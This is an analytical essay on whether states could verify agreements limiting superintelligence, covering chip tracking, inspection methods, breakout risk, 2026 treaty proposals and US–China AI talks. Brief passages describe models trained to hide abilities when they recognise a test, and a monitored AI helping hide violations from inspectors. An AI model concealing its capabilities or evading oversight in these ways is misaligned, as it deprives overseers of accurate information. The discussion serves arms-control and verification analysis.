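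These models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) are now well behind the most advanced ones, and they may have treated the crises as fiction. The results are poor evidence about what a human president would do. They matter more if presidents begin to rely on AI for advice, because a president inclined to hold back might then be advised not to.

### From a questionnaire to a real decision

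Choosing a nuclear strike on a questionnaire has no real consequences. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise the nuclear surveys for using fictional stories without real political stakes, and based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons in the 2016 election. Sagan warned against applying his Iran results directly to North Korea, which could retaliate. According to Washington Monthly, foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a real proposal for a nuclear strike, while the fictional generals in Sagan's story gave no opinion.

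Real presidents have been more restrained than the survey answers suggest. About 36,000 Americans died in the Korean War and about 58,000 in Vietnam. In the survey by Slovic and colleagues, half of the participants would have used a nuclear weapon to avoid losing 40,000 soldiers, but no president used one in either war. This comparison somewhat overstates presidents' restraint, because North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies, and presidents could not know in advance how many Americans would die. It still suggests that the surveys are better at showing what makes people more or less willing to attack than at predicting how often a government would attack.

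A more useful experiment would leave out the ground war. Former officials could read that the United States was able to disable China's weapons and AI industry, with some told the chance of success was 60% and others 99%. Some would also read that the attack would kill nobody, and others that it would kill thousands. If support rose sharply as the risk disappeared, fear of retaliation would have been the main reason for restraint. The researchers could then ask former Chinese officials to guess how the first group answered, because China's decision to wait or attack would depend on that guess, even if it was wrong.

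## Whether other states could check that a promise was kept

A government could promise not to build superintelligence, to build it only within agreed limits, or to have it but not use it against other countries. Each promise is harder to check than the one before. Checking works best when cheating requires something large and visible.

A ban is the easiest promise to check. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so a single such missile would have proved a violation. If nobody may build superintelligence, a state would at least have to explain a huge new data centre for training AI. If states may build AI within limits, the data centre is legal and inspectors have to find out what its chips are doing. If a state may have superintelligence so long as it attacks nobody, even the finished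 system is legal. The same AI on the same chips could design vaccines or plan an invasion, and the leader who eventually breaks the promise may not yet be in office when the inspectors visit.

In Aschenbrenner's deal, China would promise not to build superintelligence and the United States would promise not to attack with its own. The United States could therefore learn much more about whether China was keeping its promise than China could learn about the United States.

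### Declared and hidden computers

*Summary* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the race, lists what governments would need to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI can do. Chips are the best place to start because they are physical objects, while anyone can copy data and algorithms.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and that the resulting models have the required properties. They also have to confirm that the state is not doing large-scale computing it has not declared, in either known or hidden data centres. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991 managed only the equivalent of the first task. They found nothing wrong with the material Iraq had declared,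 while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site.

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of what it has run | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer, and owners may have to replace older chips |
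| Devices on network cables | Equipment that both sides have examined intercepts data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need newly designed hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors estimate how much computing took place, then rerun parts of the declared work to see whether it adds up | They need separate computers that both sides trust |
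| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Spying | Each state uses its own agents, hackers and intercepts | Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence |

The methods that rely on people are closest to ready because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the other three until engineers make much more progress.

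Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few. Verification devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then produce enough of them to matter. No one can currently check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules about AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after five years.

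These estimates date from July 2025 and measure time from when governments begin the work. In April 2026, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) still discussed what new tools could do.

Using several methods together should help a lot. If each of the six had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, at least one would catch it about 98% of the time. For the three that rely on people, the figure would be about 88%. But those three could all fail together if the people involved kept quiet, as nearly everyone in the Soviet germ-weapons programme did for years.

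AI could make a secret easier to keep by replacing the people who might reveal it. Suppose each person in a hidden project has a 1% chance each year of revealing it to a foreign government. With 500 people, the chance that at least one does so within a year is over 99%. With 20 people and many AIs doing research, it is about 18%.

### What inspectors might give away

Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection often fails because of a trade-off between transparency and security. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is keeping the agreement, but not so much that its rival could use the information to defeat it. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. One of their cases is Iraq, which accused the UN's weapons inspectors of spying after the 1991 war. In 1999, American officials admitted that their intelligence agencies had used the inspections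 to eavesdrop.

The trade-off could be worse for AI than for missiles, because an inspector could copy a model's weights and leave with the model itself. A full list of data centres would also show rivals where to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that rivals should be able to threaten each other's AI projects, and such a list would help them do so. But a government might refuse inspections for that reason.

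President Trump objected to sharing after his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Secrecy also limits friendly inspections. In November, METR published a study based on internal data and interviews, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", partly because the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had invited METR in, and would presumably show Chinese officials much less.

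Cold War inspectors sometimes checked compliance while seeing very little of the weapon itself. Under the INF Treaty, Americans outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk could X-ray part of a missile to tell a permitted type from a banned one, without seeing the rest of its design.

Harack and colleagues want a digital equivalent. While a data centre trains a model, its hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that commit the owner to particular data without revealing it. Later, the owner would send the data to a neutral data centre that both countries had jointly built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments and run the other country's secret tests on it. Only the results would leave the building. Some leading chips already have confidential computing features that could support this. Alternatively, devices on the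 network could produce the commitments.

This would be much better than letting foreigners read the code. But both countries would have to trust the neutral building with their most valuable secrets, and protect it from the world's best hackers. The tests could also mislead, because a developer might train a model to hide its abilities whenever it recognised a test. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might also prove a model had met a technical limit without showing that the limit made anyone safer.

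A country with superintelligence would also have an advantage over its inspectors. The system depends on secure hardware and on cryptography, where AI has already found weaknesses. If the United States had a much better AI than China, it might know how to fake a commitment long before China knew this was possible. Checks that both countries trusted while they were roughly equal could become worthless to the weaker one, even if nobody tampered with the equipment.

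### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which is one reason they expect an agreement to work. They are right that the largest projects are hard to hide. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is visible from space, and its owner has to buy chips from a few manufacturers.

It is much harder to tell what such a data centre is for. The companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to hundreds of millions of people, often using the same models and the same kinds of chips. A data centre full of AI agents writing software for customers would look much like one full of agents designing a better AI. An inspector would have to read the agents' instructions to tell them apart, which raises the problem of secrecy again. Katzke and Futerman's claim is therefore more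 convincing for a ban on all very large training runs than for a rule that allows powerful civilian AI but not superintelligence.

The size of a training run may be a poor guide to what a model can do. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of the number had typically been too high. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. A treaty with the same threshold would have missed some of the best models in the world.

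By a rough calculation, a hidden project could be small. The most advanced chip that Washington lets China buy is Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to do 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 chips would take about 29 days. With cooling, 10,000 chips need about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes, and a state could hide a project of that size in an industrial area.

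Lowering the threshold would help only to a point. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, 100 chips could exceed it in the same 290 days, and 100 chips fit in a few cabinets. Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit less effective over time. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a fifth each year, after two years the 10,000 chips could do in about 12 days what once took them 290.

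Counting chips would still be useful. Nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would need, and researchers usually run many experiments before a final training run. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A hidden project would also need chips to run its AI after training, and one with 10,000 chips could run far fewer copies than a rival with millions. The American evidence therefore weakens the case for a treaty that relies on a single number more than the case for one that limits a country's total stock of chips and inspects how it uses them.

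Washington can also track its own companies' sales much better than China's production. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to make its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. As China caught up, inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as Nvidia's order book.

### How far ahead could a cheater get?

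Aschenbrenner objects that even a few months of cheating could give a country permanent superiority. Arms-control experts call a rapid move from permitted activity to a finished weapon a breakout. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to give other countries time to respond to a breakout by ensuring that Iran would need about a year, rather than two or three months, to produce enough material for one bomb.

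For AI, the important number is how far ahead the cheater would be when its rivals restarted. Suppose China and the United States stop at the same level and one of them restarts in secret. If the other notices after two months and takes another month to restart its own programme, the cheater is three months ahead. By most outside estimates, the American lead in 2026 is also a few months, so a treaty that worked this well would leave the weaker side no worse off than it is in the present race.

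But a three-month head start could matter much more later. If AI made research ten times faster, the cheater would make as much progress in those three months as researchers now make in two and a half years. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strongest against an agreement under which both countries stop only when they are very close to superintelligence. If they stopped earlier, a cheater would have further to go, but both countries would also give up more of the benefits of AI.

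Destroying or locking up chips would also help, because a state that broke its promise would need time to replace them. If it had kept all its data centres running for customers, it could switch them to a secret project in an afternoon.

### The treaty proposals of 2026

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and ban dangerous research, including research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The research ban would directly address the problem of better algorithms, but it would be hard to enforce because people can think of new algorithms without using a data centre. Scher and colleagues think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They accept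 that new methods of building AI could weaken it, and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

MacAskill makes a much less demanding proposal in a note published by Forethought in January 2026. He suggests that the United States commit in advance to pause frontier AI for one month when an expert panel decides that an intelligence explosion is about to begin. During that month, countries would meet to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and other problems. Any country could send delegates if it also paused, let others verify its pause, and did not steal American models.

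MacAskill sensibly wants the convention to meet before one country becomes far stronger than the rest, while the others can still threaten to withhold equipment or steal the technology. A month-long pause also limits the damage from cheating, because a rival that secretly kept working throughout would gain at most a month on the United States. That matters little if the United States is at least a year ahead, as Trump claims, but rather more if it is four months ahead. MacAskill admits that the pause might be too long if the lead is small. The inspectors would have to be ready before the pause began, because a month is too short to build a new verification system.

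MacAskill also considers the objection that the treaties would be useless because the United States would soon have all the power. He replies that the United States might choose to keep them, or that the treaties could require countries to develop later AI together. The first reply assumes the restraint that other countries would want the treaty to guarantee. The second is much better, because a country that helps to run a superintelligence does not have to inspect it from outside. But MacAskill expects the United States to be "calling the shots" at the convention, so it might not agree to joint development.

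The most ambitious plan is *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group calls it Plan A and offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They forbid rapid progress driven by automated research and let several companies in different countries reach similar levels of capability. Data centres that train frontier models publish their methods, while those that serve customers keep their work private. If the deal collapses, the chips made under it are destroyed, in some cases through kill switches held by the other side, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

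Publishing the research would remove much of the trade-off between transparency and security, because there would be fewer secrets to protect. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes it as a way to learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. But a hidden project could then also learn everything the legal ones had learned. In *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, the two countries would track 98.5% of chips. If the world had 20 million chips like the H200, the untracked 1.5% would be 300,000. Together they could do 10²⁶ operations in about ten days, though they would probably belong to many different owners. The same summary allows one to two years to develop the verification technology, which is less time than Harack and colleagues expected some of the hardware to take.

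Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the harder problem is agreeing on who will be ahead. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably reject it for the same reason. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman is right that inspectors cannot settle this, but better inspection could change what each side would accept, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less need for a large lead to protect itself.

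### What Trump and Xi agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed only to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Trump made clear that he would not accept limits on American progress. A few days earlier, he had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

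Bessent announced in November that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to warn each other promptly about serious incidents and to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could be a useful start, since engineers who compare tests may later find it easier to agree on joint ones. But sharing testing methods does not let either country test the other's models.

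Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account is less specific. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua report carried by Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's official summary also promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

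The more precise commitment comes from an American official's television interview. It goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. An inspector who examined a weapon with a button for a human operator might not be able to tell whether a software update would remove the need to press it.

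The agreement would also do little to stop a conquest, even if both countries kept it. A president who ordered an AI to disarm China would be a human involved in a military decision, so the order would comply. The agreement might prevent a war that nobody ordered, which is valuable but different from restraint.

### Checking a promise not to attack

Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls conduct the plan's weakest link. That is a problem for every promise about how a state will use superintelligence. Harack and colleagues point out that states can develop and stockpile cyberweapons in secret, and that the victim of a cyberattack often cannot tell who did it.

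Governments could test whether inspectors can do better. The United States and Britain, as allies, might run the first exercise. An American team would use a monitored AI to plan a cyberattack on an imaginary country and hide the work among ordinary defence tasks. British inspectors would try to find it with only the access that China would get. If the Americans staged 29 violations and the inspectors caught them all, governments could be 95% confident that the inspectors would catch at least 90% of violations of that kind. The organisers should also count false accusations and have a separate team try to work out American secrets from what the inspectors saw. China would need to run its own version before it believed the results.

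An inspection system that caught every violation by a 2026 model might catch none by a superintelligence. Inspectors would have to keep detecting violations as the monitored AI improved, even when it was helping to hide them, and they would probably need AI of similar ability.

The inspectors would also need to stay. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The expulsion was a clear warning, but once a state had a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals could not act on such a warning. Only a foreclosure guarantee that blocked the attack itself would still protect them.

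Promises about the equipment that an attack requires would be easier to check. The 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale imagines would have to go into orbit, where everyone could see them, so a state could promise to launch no more than a few hundred and rivals could count them. Limits on military robots might work similarly if inspectors could visit the factories. These promises would not cover cyberattacks or weapons nobody has thought of yet, but they would at least force an aggressor to rely on those.
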